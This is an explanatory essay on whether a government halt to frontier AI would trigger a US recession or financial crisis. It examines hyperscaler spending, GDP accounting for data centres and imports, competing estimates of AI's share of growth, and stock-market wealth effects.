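# Would halting AI now trigger a financial crisis? AI investment in the US economy and stock market

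## The argument that the economy can no longer afford a halt

Artificial intelligence has become one of the largest investment projects in the United States. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings filled with specialised chips and heavy power and cooling equipment. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft do most of the spending. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers, and many counts also include Oracle. Their spending on buildings, chips and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex, which means money spent on things that last for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026.

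While the building went on, researchers, some politicians and eventually the heads of leading AI laboratories argued that work on frontier models, the most capable ones, should slow or stop because they could do great harm. A common reply, which does not address the danger, is that the US economy now depends so heavily on AI that a government could not halt frontier development without causing a recession or a financial crisis, and so would not try.

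This argument combines an economic claim, that a halt would be very costly, with a political claim, that a halt therefore won't happen. People who make the argument often move from the first claim to the second without noticing. A halt could happen despite a high cost, and the government could refuse one for other reasons even if the cost were low.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI spending and AI share prices hold up US growth and household wealth.
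2. A halt would remove them suddenly.
3. The loss would cause a recession or a financial crisis.
4. No government knowingly causes a recession or a financial crisis.
5. So a halt is out of reach once AI's weight in the economy is large enough.

Each premise requires different evidence. National accounts, the make-up of share indices and figures on household wealth can settle most of premise 1. Premise 2 depends on what exactly the government stops and how companies respond, and the behaviour of markets after real pauses provides a little evidence. Premise 3 requires the most data and analysis: estimates of how much households cut spending when shares fall, data on who lent for the data centres, the history of investment busts, and economic models.

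Premise 4 is about how governments behave, so the evidence for it has to come from what governments have done, not from growth figures. That record contains at least one counterexample. In the spring of 2020, governors across the United States closed large parts of their states' economies to slow a virus, knowing that output would collapse. Voters could see that emergency around them, and a halt to AI might not have the same backing. Still, "no government ever" is too strong, and the premise has to become something like "no government does so without a danger that the public already believes in".

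The conclusion applies only once AI's weight is "large enough", and the people who make the argument do not say how large that is. If such a threshold exists, opponents of frontier AI also have a reason to seek a halt before AI reaches it. Dickens (2026), who wants a pause as soon as possible, makes this case in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*. He argues that AI that could do most human jobs would be worth so much that lobbyists and investors would fight any halt. He also gives the main counterpoint, that people who lose their jobs to AI may come to dislike it enough to outweigh this financial pressure.

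### Who has argued this way

The best-known version comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On 24 November 2025 he wrote on X that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards" (Asianet Newsable, *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*, 2025). Some readers took the post as a first step toward a government bailout of AI companies. Sacks replied the next day that he opposed a bailout and saw no need for one.

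He was citing the Wall Street Journal, but the figure was misreported. Asianet Newsable reported that AI investment accounted for nearly half of US gross domestic product in the first half of 2025. According to the Journal article he appears to have meant, which Mint carried, it accounted for as much as half of the *growth* in GDP. GDP grew at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in those months, so half of that growth is 0.8 percent of GDP.

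In November 2025, Sacks was talking about investors who might pull back. By May 2026, two months after he left the White House post, he was applying the point to a deliberate stop: "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75 percent. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, traced the number to official data in which information-processing equipment, software, and research and development together added 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2 percent. Those categories include payroll software and drug trials as well as AI, so 75 percent is closer to an upper bound than a measurement of AI's share. Sacks also addressed the politics, remarking that polls might show AI to be unpopular but that economic growth was popular.

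In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that frontier AI should advance more slowly, and Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. In the long post that The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes, he mentioned product liability, China and the companies' wish to shape regulation in their own favour, but not recession. One can reconcile this with what he wrote in May, since two companies slowing their own work is much less than a stop to progress. But his response suggests that he objects to compulsion at least as much as to the economic damage.

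Investors took the calls for a slowdown more literally. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg story, quotes Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the wealth manager Ameriprise. He reasoned that slower AI development would probably slow capital spending, which would reset profit expectations for every company in the chain. He expected a severe headwind because the stock market was so concentrated in AI. Jim Morrow, who runs the investment firm Callodine Capital Management, doubted that people grasped how closely the market and the economy were tied to AI. The Nasdaq fell 1 percent on the first trading day after the calls, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

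Economists had already linked the health of the US economy to AI spending. Fortune (2025) reported that George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank told clients in September 2025 that AI machines appeared to be saving the US economy. The bank also warned that the spending could not keep accelerating. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Paul Krugman expects that a burst AI bubble would almost surely bring a recession.

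Krugman and Saravelos were not writing about a government-ordered halt, though, and it takes a separate argument to show that a halt would have similar effects to a burst bubble. When a bubble bursts, investors have learned that the product earns less than they hoped. After a halt, existing models might keep earning money, and the government could choose when to impose it and prepare relief. But a legal ban leaves companies less room to adjust gradually than a loss of confidence does, and nobody could count on a rebound while the ban lasted.

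Not everyone who fears the cost of a halt concludes that the economy can't afford one. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause would be bad policy and worse politics, yet he concedes that shutting down the AI supply chain is "costly, but not strictly speaking impossible". When President Trump refused a slowdown in September 2026, the main reason he gave was competition with China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The financial harm he mentioned was to the AI companies themselves, which he said strong regulation would drive into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His refusal is therefore weak evidence that fear of a recession prevents a government from halting AI.

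### How a dollar travels from investors to builders

For years, the hyperscalers paid for data centres with part of their profits from ordinary products, such as Google advertisements and Microsoft Office subscriptions. Those profits no longer cover their planned spending. NDTV reports that their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, is disappearing, so they sell bonds and shares to investors. West (2026) warned the Senate Banking Committee in June that the industry was relying more and more on complex and opaque financial instruments. Some of the money comes from private credit, which means loans that investment funds and other non-banks negotiate privately.

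Investors also fund the hyperscalers' data centres indirectly, through the AI laboratories. US venture capital funding topped $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and almost all of it went to AI-related start-ups. OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of what they raise on computing power, which they rent largely from hyperscalers. Sometimes the investor is also a supplier. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. Analysts call this circular financing, because the supplier funds a customer whose spending comes back as the supplier's sales.

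Hyperscalers spend more on hardware than on anything else, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. They buy chips from Nvidia and its rivals, and memory from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Analysts expect Nvidia to make $239 billion in net income on $410 billion in revenue in its fiscal year ending in January 2027, or about 58 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. But most of the chips are imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so much of this spending adds almost nothing to US output even though it does a great deal for Nvidia's share price.

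The spending that stays in the US pays for concrete, generators, switchgear, cooling systems and wages. Ben Kaplan of Turner Construction, a large builder, told the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that a data centre takes between 100 and 5,000 people to build. Data centres then made up about 35 percent of Turner's US backlog, up from 13 percent five years earlier. Hyperscalers also lease capacity from firms such as CoreWeave, which borrow to equip data centres and rent out the servers. Partly for this reason, capex understates the hyperscalers' commitments. The four largest owe almost $2.4 trillion in leases, energy contracts and similar obligations, most of it for AI.

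The spending plans themselves have grown at every turn until this autumn. After first-quarter results the four companies' plans for 2026 came to as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Fitzgerald's count of 30 October puts them here, in billions of dollars:

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
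| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft trimmed its figure because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is little evidence that it wants to invest less. Together the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. These totals cover all capex, including Amazon's warehouses, so they somewhat overstate AI spending. When Sacks wrote his post, Bank of America expected the same four companies to spend $404 billion in 2026. They now plan to spend about 80 percent more, and investors expect over $1 trillion in 2027. The economy has moved quickly towards the threshold in the argument's last step, wherever that threshold is.

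### Training halt, construction halt, full halt

People who say that "a halt" would wreck the economy seldom say which flow of money it would cut. Three forms need separate names.

A **training halt** stops new frontier training runs but lets existing models keep running. Laboratories would keep selling access to them, and data centres would still earn money from running them for users (inference).

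A **construction halt** stops the building and equipping of new AI data centres. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on data-centre construction. Leicht thinks the moratorium would crash the AI market.

A **full halt** combines the two and also limits the use of the most capable existing models, which reduces current revenue as well as future growth.

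For a construction halt, premise 2 is close to true by definition, because the government forbids the spending and orders for chips and generators stop. For a training halt, it is a forecast about what the hyperscalers would decide. They might cancel data centres because nobody needs room to train a successor model, or keep building because demand for the current models already exceeds what they can serve. Saglimbene forecasts a cut in spending, saying that slower development makes slower capex likely. Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* extends this to suppliers, arguing that laboratories that slow their plans may buy less computing power, and that investors in Nvidia, AMD and Micron would worry about orders well before any were cancelled. That is plausible, but share prices can fall on the worry alone while construction continues.

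### A share-price fall, a recession and a financial crisis

The argument's third step also does not distinguish between outcomes of very different size. A fall in share prices makes shareholders poorer on paper. The Nasdaq 100, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 11 percent between 2 June and 29 July 2026, but in November Krugman was still discussing a recession as a possibility.

A **recession** is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts for months. The dot-com bust led to a fairly mild one in 2001, even though the S&P 500 lost about half its value and the Nasdaq nearly 80 percent, according to Sofokleous10's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026). Planet Money's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026) says the recession was mild partly because debt had played a smaller role in that boom, which limited the financial fallout.

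In a **financial crisis**, losses damage lenders so badly that they cut off credit even to people and firms that had no part in the original bad investment. The housing bust caused one in 2008.

Forecasts for AI depend heavily on which of these the forecaster considers. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, estimates that if share wealth fell by $10 trillion and people spent two cents less for each dollar lost, consumption would drop by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. He thinks this would probably not tip an otherwise healthy economy into recession. His estimate leaves out the lost investment, and the economy might not be healthy. Peter Berezin of BCA Research, an investment research firm, considered both in the Journal article and thought that a collapse in capex on top of a fragile labour market would probably cause a recession. He thought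 there was too little AI debt at the time, November 2025, to cause a financial crisis directly, but the borrowing has grown since.

This matters because the worse the feared outcome is, the stronger premise 4 becomes and the weaker premise 3 becomes. If the fear is a recession like that of 2001, premise 3 is fairly believable, but the claim that no government would ever accept such a recession is weak. Almost any government would be very reluctant to risk a repeat of 2008, but premise 3 is then doubtful. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* argues that a slump in technology shares would hurt consumption and some specialised funds, but would cause a financial crisis only if banks, insurers and other mainstream institutions took the losses. It finds little sign that these institutions are heavily exposed to AI shares and places the doubt in their exposure to private credit. Pension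 funds and insurance companies supply most of this credit, commercial banks lend to the funds that extend it, and there is very little public information about who holds the riskier pieces.

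## How much of US growth comes from AI investment

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. To calculate US GDP, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adds up what households, businesses, governments and foreign customers spend. It then subtracts imports, because part of that spending pays for goods made abroad, including most AI hardware. Estimates of AI's share of growth range from about an eighth to nearly half, even for the same nine months, mainly because some economists subtract AI imports and others don't.

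### How GDP counts a data centre

A new data centre enters GDP as business investment. The building counts as a structure, the servers as computer equipment and the software as intellectual property. The national accounts have no category for AI, so economists have to choose the ones that seem closest.

Suppose a company spends $100 on a data centre, of which $75 buys servers from abroad and $25 pays American builders and electricians. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $75, so GDP rises by $25. BEA subtracts the imports only to remove the $75 of foreign production it had counted as investment, so the subtraction doesn't mean that the servers harmed the economy.

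The imported share of AI investment is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, traces the supply chain. Nvidia and other American companies design the chips, but factories in Asia make most of them, and in 2025 the United States imported the finished servers largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Installing one modern rack of servers costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power supply and cooling. The rack itself makes up about two-thirds of that. If the whole rack were imported and everything else were American, imports would make up 67 percent of the cost. Imported cooling and electrical equipment would raise that share and American components in the rack would lower it, so 50 and 75 percent are reasonable low and high estimates.

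The official figures may also miss some American output. When an Nvidia chip arrives inside a server from Mexico, the server's price includes Nvidia's profit, which ought to appear elsewhere in the accounts as an American export of services. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the statistics may not record all of this income. Given Nvidia's profit margin, the gap could be large. If so, a halt would reduce American income by more than the import figures suggest, though Nvidia's shareholders would bear much more of the loss than builders or factory workers.

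Once a data centre opens, the effect of its computing services on GDP depends on who buys them. A consumer's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, but a car maker's is not counted separately because its cost is already part of the price of the cars. When an AI laboratory rents computing power to train a model and records the cost as research, that cost counts as investment. A training halt would therefore lower measured GDP even if construction continued, unless the laboratories used the same computers to serve paying customers.

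Carpinelli and colleagues think these services could soon add about as much to GDP as the building work has. They calculate that a fully used rack earns back its cost in about a year at cloud companies' published rental prices, and assume that final users buy a large part of the output. However, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, cites bank data suggesting that only 2 to 3 percent of American households so far pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month. Business customers matter more, and much of what they buy goes into other products. Of the three kinds of halt, only a full halt would limit these sales.

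### Why a small share of GDP can account for most of its growth

A spending category's contribution to growth measures how much GDP rose because spending in that category rose. One can estimate it by multiplying the category's share of GDP by its growth rate. In the first quarter of 2025, information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of US GDP, and spending on them grew at an annual rate of 36 percent. They therefore added roughly 1.4 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, which can be nearly all of the growth in a slow-growing economy.

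The same arithmetic works differently once spending levels off. Take an economy that produces about $1,000 a year, in which companies spend $20 on the domestic part of data centres:

- If they spend $30 the next year, data centres add $10, or 1 percentage point of growth.
- If they spend $30 again the year after, data centres add nothing to growth, although they still make up 3 percent of the economy.
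- If they then stop, GDP loses the whole $30, and growth is 3 points lower than it would have been.

AI investment can stop contributing to growth without a halt if companies spend the same amount two years running. A halt could still cause large economic losses at that point, because those losses depend on the level of spending. The percentages that politicians quote describe the increase in spending.

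BEA reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, which is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. A reported rate of 4 percent therefore means that GDP rose by about 1 percent that quarter.

### Estimates for 2025

The most widely quoted figure comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that without information-processing equipment and software, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. The two categories accounted for 92 percent of growth, but they also include ordinary office computers and all business software, and Furman did not subtract imports. The Wall Street Journal's estimate of "as much as half", which Sacks misquoted, refers to the same six months.

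Three estimates for the first three quarters of 2025 are easier to compare, because they cover the same months and start from the same growth rate of about 2.5 percent. The investment bank Jefferies attributed 44 percent of growth to AI investment. According to Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock*, the bank found that real GDP rose by $438 billion, of which $193 billion came from investment in data centres, information-processing equipment and software. Jefferies attributed another 61 percent to consumers. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because other items, including imports, reduced growth, and Jefferies did not subtract the imports caused by AI investment from AI's share.

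Carpinelli and colleagues did subtract technology imports from technology investment, and put the remaining contribution at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points in the three quarters, or about 20 percent of growth. Consumer spending contributed more in every quarter, at 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, attributed only 0.3 of the 2.5 points of growth to AI-related sectors, or 12 percent, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*. Allen could hardly have reached that figure without subtracting imports.

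Subtracting imports can make AI's contribution to growth look too small in a single quarter. Imports of computers and parts grew at an annual rate of 236 percent in early 2025, and Panday and Gruenwald of S&P Global attribute part of the year's jump to companies importing equipment before new tariffs applied. Some of those computers probably sat in warehouses for a while. The accounts record stored goods as a change in inventories, which is a separate part of investment from spending on equipment. Subtracting all the imports from that quarter's spending on equipment and software therefore also subtracts stored computers that the spending figure doesn't include.

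Measuring domestic production instead of spending avoids the problem, because production excludes imports. Carpinelli and colleagues added up the output of American computer manufacturers, data processors and computer-systems designers. By this measure, technology contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, about 40 percent of the total for that half-year. The figure covers all of information technology, so it is too high for AI alone, but it suggests that the lowest estimates understate what the AI boom added to American output.

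### Estimates for 2026

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank, uses the most careful method so far. It adds up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts, scaled down because some imported computers go to consumers. By this method, AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. Before subtracting 0.45 points for net imports, the contribution was about 1.2 points.

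Sacks put AI's share of growth for the same quarter at 75 percent. The Fed economists' figure is lower, about 35 percent, because they subtract imports and leave out research and development.

Estimates from their method can also change a lot from one quarter to the next. In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and only 0.14 after. Companies were still building quickly, but they bought an unusual amount of hardware from abroad.

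Soto and colleagues warn that their categories fit AI only loosely. Software is one of the two largest contributors, and much business software has nothing to do with AI. Power facilities serve factories as well as data centres. But the estimate also leaves out communication equipment, some of which goes into data centres. It probably subtracts too few imports as well. AI-related products made up 23 percent of all US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, cited by Axios. About half of these were computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment and cooling systems that the estimate does not subtract.

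A stricter subtraction of imports can remove almost all of AI investment's contribution to growth. A post on the economics blog Econbrowser, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), compared investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. The two roughly cancelled out except in the second quarter.

Knightley calculated AI investment's share of US growth in three ways for the year to the second quarter of 2026, and the results varied widely with the definition used. All information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction together accounted for 50 percent of growth. Computers and software alone, without photocopiers and medical instruments, accounted for 44 percent. Subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors reduced this to 36 percent. He then allowed for technology spending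 unrelated to AI and settled on about a third.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted | Part of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | No | 92% |
| Jefferies | First three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus data centres | No | 44% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Yes | About 20% |
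| Allen (Pantheon) | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related sectors | Probably | 12% |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software, research and development | No | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | In part | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes | 36% |

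All of these percentages also depend on the growth rate they are divided by, which BEA keeps revising. Growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 2 percent in the data Sacks used, and 1.6 percent when Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reported an earlier version of the Fed economists' estimate, 0.63 points. BEA then raised its growth figure to 2.1 percent and later to 2.5. If AI's contribution stayed at 0.73 points through the last revision, its share of growth fell from 35 to 29 percent with no change in the amount of building.

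BEA also revised growth in the second quarter of 2026 upward, from 1.5 percent in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2 percent a month later. Average growth in the first half of 2025 is now about 2 percent, up from the 1.6 percent on which the early estimates were based. Unless BEA also raised its figure for technology investment, this revision would lower Furman's 92 percent to roughly 72 percent.

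US economic growth accelerated in the third quarter of 2026. BEA's first estimate was 3.4 percent, which *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026) raised to 4.3 percent. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to AI building and software investment and to consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in information-processing equipment and 9.6 percent in software, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026). If the two still made up about 4 percent of GDP, they added between 0.4 and 1.5 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports, depending on how the spending was divided between them.

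Imports offset much of AI investment's contribution to growth, and possibly all of it. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, reports that trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth as exports fell and imports surged, partly because of AI chips. Consumer spending added 2.5 points. This is evidence against the idea that data centres alone keep the economy growing, although some consumers spent more because AI shares had made them richer, an effect none of these estimates includes.

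### Whether the economy would have shrunk without AI

Even at face value, Furman's figure doesn't show that the United States would have been in recession without AI, though people often cite it as evidence. Output that grows by 0.1 percent is stagnating, not falling. Subtracting imports from AI's contribution also leaves more growth for the rest of the economy, about 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026 by the Fed economists' estimate.

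A more basic problem with the claim is that subtracting one component of GDP does not show what the others would have been without it. The same method gives an absurd result for trade. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, growth was 3.4 percent after trade subtracted 3.3 percentage points. By this reasoning, the economy would have grown by 6.7 percent with no foreign trade at all, but American factories and shops could not have carried on as before without foreign goods.

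Data centres use electricians, power, land and borrowed money that other projects also need. Furman reasoned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, which "in very rough terms" might have replaced about half of what AI added. Applying that estimate to his figures gives weak but positive growth of about 0.8 percent in the first half of 2025.

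There is some evidence of this crowding out. Knightley found that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, and he thinks technology spending displaced it. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres displaced home building, while Boston 25 News attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both explanations could be right if heavy borrowing for data centres helps keep interest rates high.

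But other investment may have been weak for reasons unrelated to AI. Panday and Gruenwald point to policy uncertainty as well as borrowing costs. If companies postponed new factories because they could not predict tariffs, they would not have built them even if electricians had been cheaper, and growth without AI would have been closer to Furman's 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured how much of the weakness each cause explains, so his estimate of "half" is an informed guess.

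Panday and Gruenwald also compare actual GDP with what it would have been if spending on data centres, power construction, information-processing equipment, software, and research and development had kept growing at its 2011–2022 trend. By this measure, the boom had made GDP about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025. This comparison is better than assuming zero technology investment because it excludes spending that would have happened anyway, but it still does not account for how the workers and money would otherwise have been used.

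The objection is weaker for a sudden halt than for the history of 2025. Furman was imagining an economy in which the boom had never happened and builders and lenders had been doing other things all along. After a sudden halt, an electrician has to find another site, a developer needs permits before starting on houses, and a factory that makes cooling systems for servers may have no other customers. Other work would replace much of the lost output over a few years, but little in the first few months.

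The effect of a halt would also depend on the state of the wider economy. In the third quarter of 2026, purchases by American households and businesses grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent. By October, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, had reached 3.3 percent. Brown thought the strong growth gave the Federal Reserve more room to raise interest rates. When builders are short of workers and the Federal Reserve is trying to restrain demand, other projects can take over idle resources more quickly than in a slump. The Federal Reserve could also respond to a halt by cutting rates.

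### What a construction halt would subtract

If construction halted, the US economy would directly lose the domestic part of what companies would otherwise have spent. Early in 2026, the investment firm Apollo calculated that hyperscaler capital expenditure of $646 billion would equal about 2 percent of US GDP, as Edwards reports, which implies a GDP of roughly $32 trillion. The four largest spenders now plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, or 2.3 percent of that GDP.

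Some of this money goes to data centres in other countries and adds nothing to American GDP. The research organisation Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of hyperscaler spending takes place in the United States. The table shows the annual loss with and without this correction. The last row uses the companies' third-quarter pace of $210 billion in three months.

| Spending that stops | Amount per year | Loss if 50% is imported | Loss if 75% is imported |
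|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2026, if all spent in the US | $730 billion | $365 billion (1.1% of GDP) | $183 billion (0.6%) |
| Plans for 2026, US part | $511 billion | $256 billion (0.8%) | $128 billion (0.4%) |
| Third-quarter pace, US part | $588 billion | $294 billion (0.9%) | $147 billion (0.5%) |

The totals include spending that a halt to AI data centres would not affect, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. But Amazon accumulated those assets over many years, and its new spending is much more focused on AI. The company said that the "vast majority" of its capital expenditure for 2025 would go to AI, so the correction for warehouses should be modest.

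The totals also exclude data centres that Oracle, CoreWeave and other companies build, including those they lease to the four companies, and power plants that utilities build to supply them. This excluded spending could easily exceed the warehouse spending that the totals include. A fair estimate of the direct loss in late 2026 is 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP, and the upper half of that range seems more likely if other companies' projects stop too.

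Spread over a year, a loss of 0.8 percent would cut growth from 2.2 percent to 1.4 percent. If all the spending ended within a single quarter, the same loss would take about 3.2 points off that quarter's published growth rate, because BEA multiplies a quarter's change by roughly four. Growth of 2.2 percent, as in the second quarter of 2026, would become a decline of 1 percent, while the third quarter's 4.3 percent would drop to about 1.1 percent.

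After that quarter the spending would be at zero, so the direct loss would not reduce growth again. A construction halt would cause a recession only if other spending fell too, either because builders without work cut back or because falling share prices and bad loans made households and companies do so.

If imports make up about 75 percent of the spending, a halt would hurt foreign suppliers more than Americans. The four companies plan to spend $511 billion in the United States in 2026, so at that share a halt would reduce output in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Mexico and Vietnam by about $383 billion. American factories have begun to make some of the chips, with help from federal subsidies. As they take over more of the work, each dollar spent on a data centre will add more to US GDP, and a halt will reduce GDP by more.

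## Share indices, household wealth and spending

The share prices of AI companies may matter more to the US economy than the data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effects. Data-centre investment alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the hardware. The accompanying rise in share prices roughly doubled the effect, to about 0.6 percent of GDP, and together the two had cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The model is roughly symmetric, so if the building stopped and the share gains disappeared, GDP would fall by about the same amount, but faster than it rose.

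Share prices affect the rest of the economy mainly through households, which spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall. Economists call this the wealth effect. Its size depends on how much households have in shares and how much they cut their spending for each dollar they lose.

### How an index becomes concentrated

The S&P 500 tracks the shares of about 500 large American companies and weights each company by its market value. In a smaller index of ten companies worth $10 billion each, every company would have a weight of 10 percent. If one company's value rises to $60 billion and the others don't change, it makes up 40 percent of the new $150 billion total. If its share price then halves, the index falls by 20 percent, even though the other nine companies are worth as much as before.

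An index fund buys every company in its index in proportion to the company's weight. Someone who puts $100 into a fund that follows this index therefore buys $40 of the largest company, whether or not they have an opinion about it. Many Americans own such funds through a 401(k), a retirement account that employees fund with part of their wages and whose losses they bear themselves. In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published, the economist Furman said that basically all his financial assets were in one fund that holds companies from around the world. He therefore owns the AI companies, although he doesn't know whether AI is a bubble.

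At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies made up roughly 40 percent of the S&P 500, and Nvidia alone made up more than 7 percent. In early 2000, the top ten made up a little over a quarter.

Sources differ on which shares count as "AI-related". The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社) reported that such shares made up close to half of the S&P 500 in November 2026, but did not list the companies (*互联网泡沫+次贷危机”，AI若暴雷美国经济真伤不起？*, 2026). A better-defined group is the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, put their combined value at $20.4 trillion in October 2025 in his newsletter, econjared. But the group includes Apple and Tesla, which earn most of their money from phones and cars, and excludes Broadcom, Micron and Oracle, which sell a great deal to data centres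 or rent them out.

A halt would destroy only part of this value. Alphabet would still sell advertisements and Microsoft would still sell Office subscriptions, and under a construction halt both would save the money they now spend on new data centres. But Nvidia would lose most of its orders. If AI-related shares make up half of the index and lose half their value while all other shares hold steady, the index falls by 25 percent.

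American shares are also expensive by historical standards. One common measure, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, divides share prices by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. According to Mint's *Is the market right or wrong about India’s prospects*, the ratio reached 40.8 in May 2026. It had exceeded 40 only once before in 145 years, around the dot-com peak of early 2000.

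However, technology shares have outperformed the rest of the market by less than they did in 2000, according to EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, the source of Josh Bivens's estimate of lost consumption. Nir Kaissar of Bloomberg, whose article Bernstein discusses, argues that the comparison with 2000 fails because the Magnificent Seven have strong earnings. Those earnings are a good defence against a change of mood among investors but a weaker one against a halt, because Nvidia earns its profits from construction that the government would forbid.

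### Who owns the shares

Shares make up about 35 percent of US households' net worth (what they own minus what they owe), up from 26 percent at the dot-com peak in 2000, 财联社 reports. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, by Bigot and Espic (2026) of the French central bank, puts the figure at nearly 40 percent of household wealth before subtracting debts, compared with 15 percent in France. If both US figures counted the same shares, the 40 percent figure should be lower than the 35 percent one, because wealth before debts is larger than net worth. Bigot and Espic probably count more things as shares, such as stakes in private companies.

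The richest 1 percent of households owned more than half of the shares and mutual funds that individuals held in the second quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve data. If losses were proportional to ownership, these households would bear more than $5 trillion of a $10 trillion fall in the value of those holdings. Households without shares would lose nothing directly, though some of their members might lose their jobs if richer people spent less.

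This concentration could make a crash either more or less dangerous for the economy. A very rich household can lose a lot of money without changing how it lives, so each dollar it loses reduces spending by less than a dollar lost by other households. But rich households also account for much of the recent growth in spending. According to Jared Bernstein's *How's The American Consumer Doing?*, the stock wealth of the richest 10 percent rose by $7 trillion in 2025 after inflation. Mark Zandi and his colleagues at Moody's estimate that real spending has been flat for most consumers and has boomed at the top. They use a survey of household finances to divide national spending among households, and Bernstein says he wouldn't swear by the exact numbers. If they are right about the pattern, few other households could make up for a cut in spending by the rich.

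A fall in share prices would affect many more people politically than economically. A worker with $60,000 of shares in a 401(k) would lose $15,000 if prices fell by a quarter. That worker might cut spending by only a few hundred dollars a year, but would notice the loss and might blame the government.

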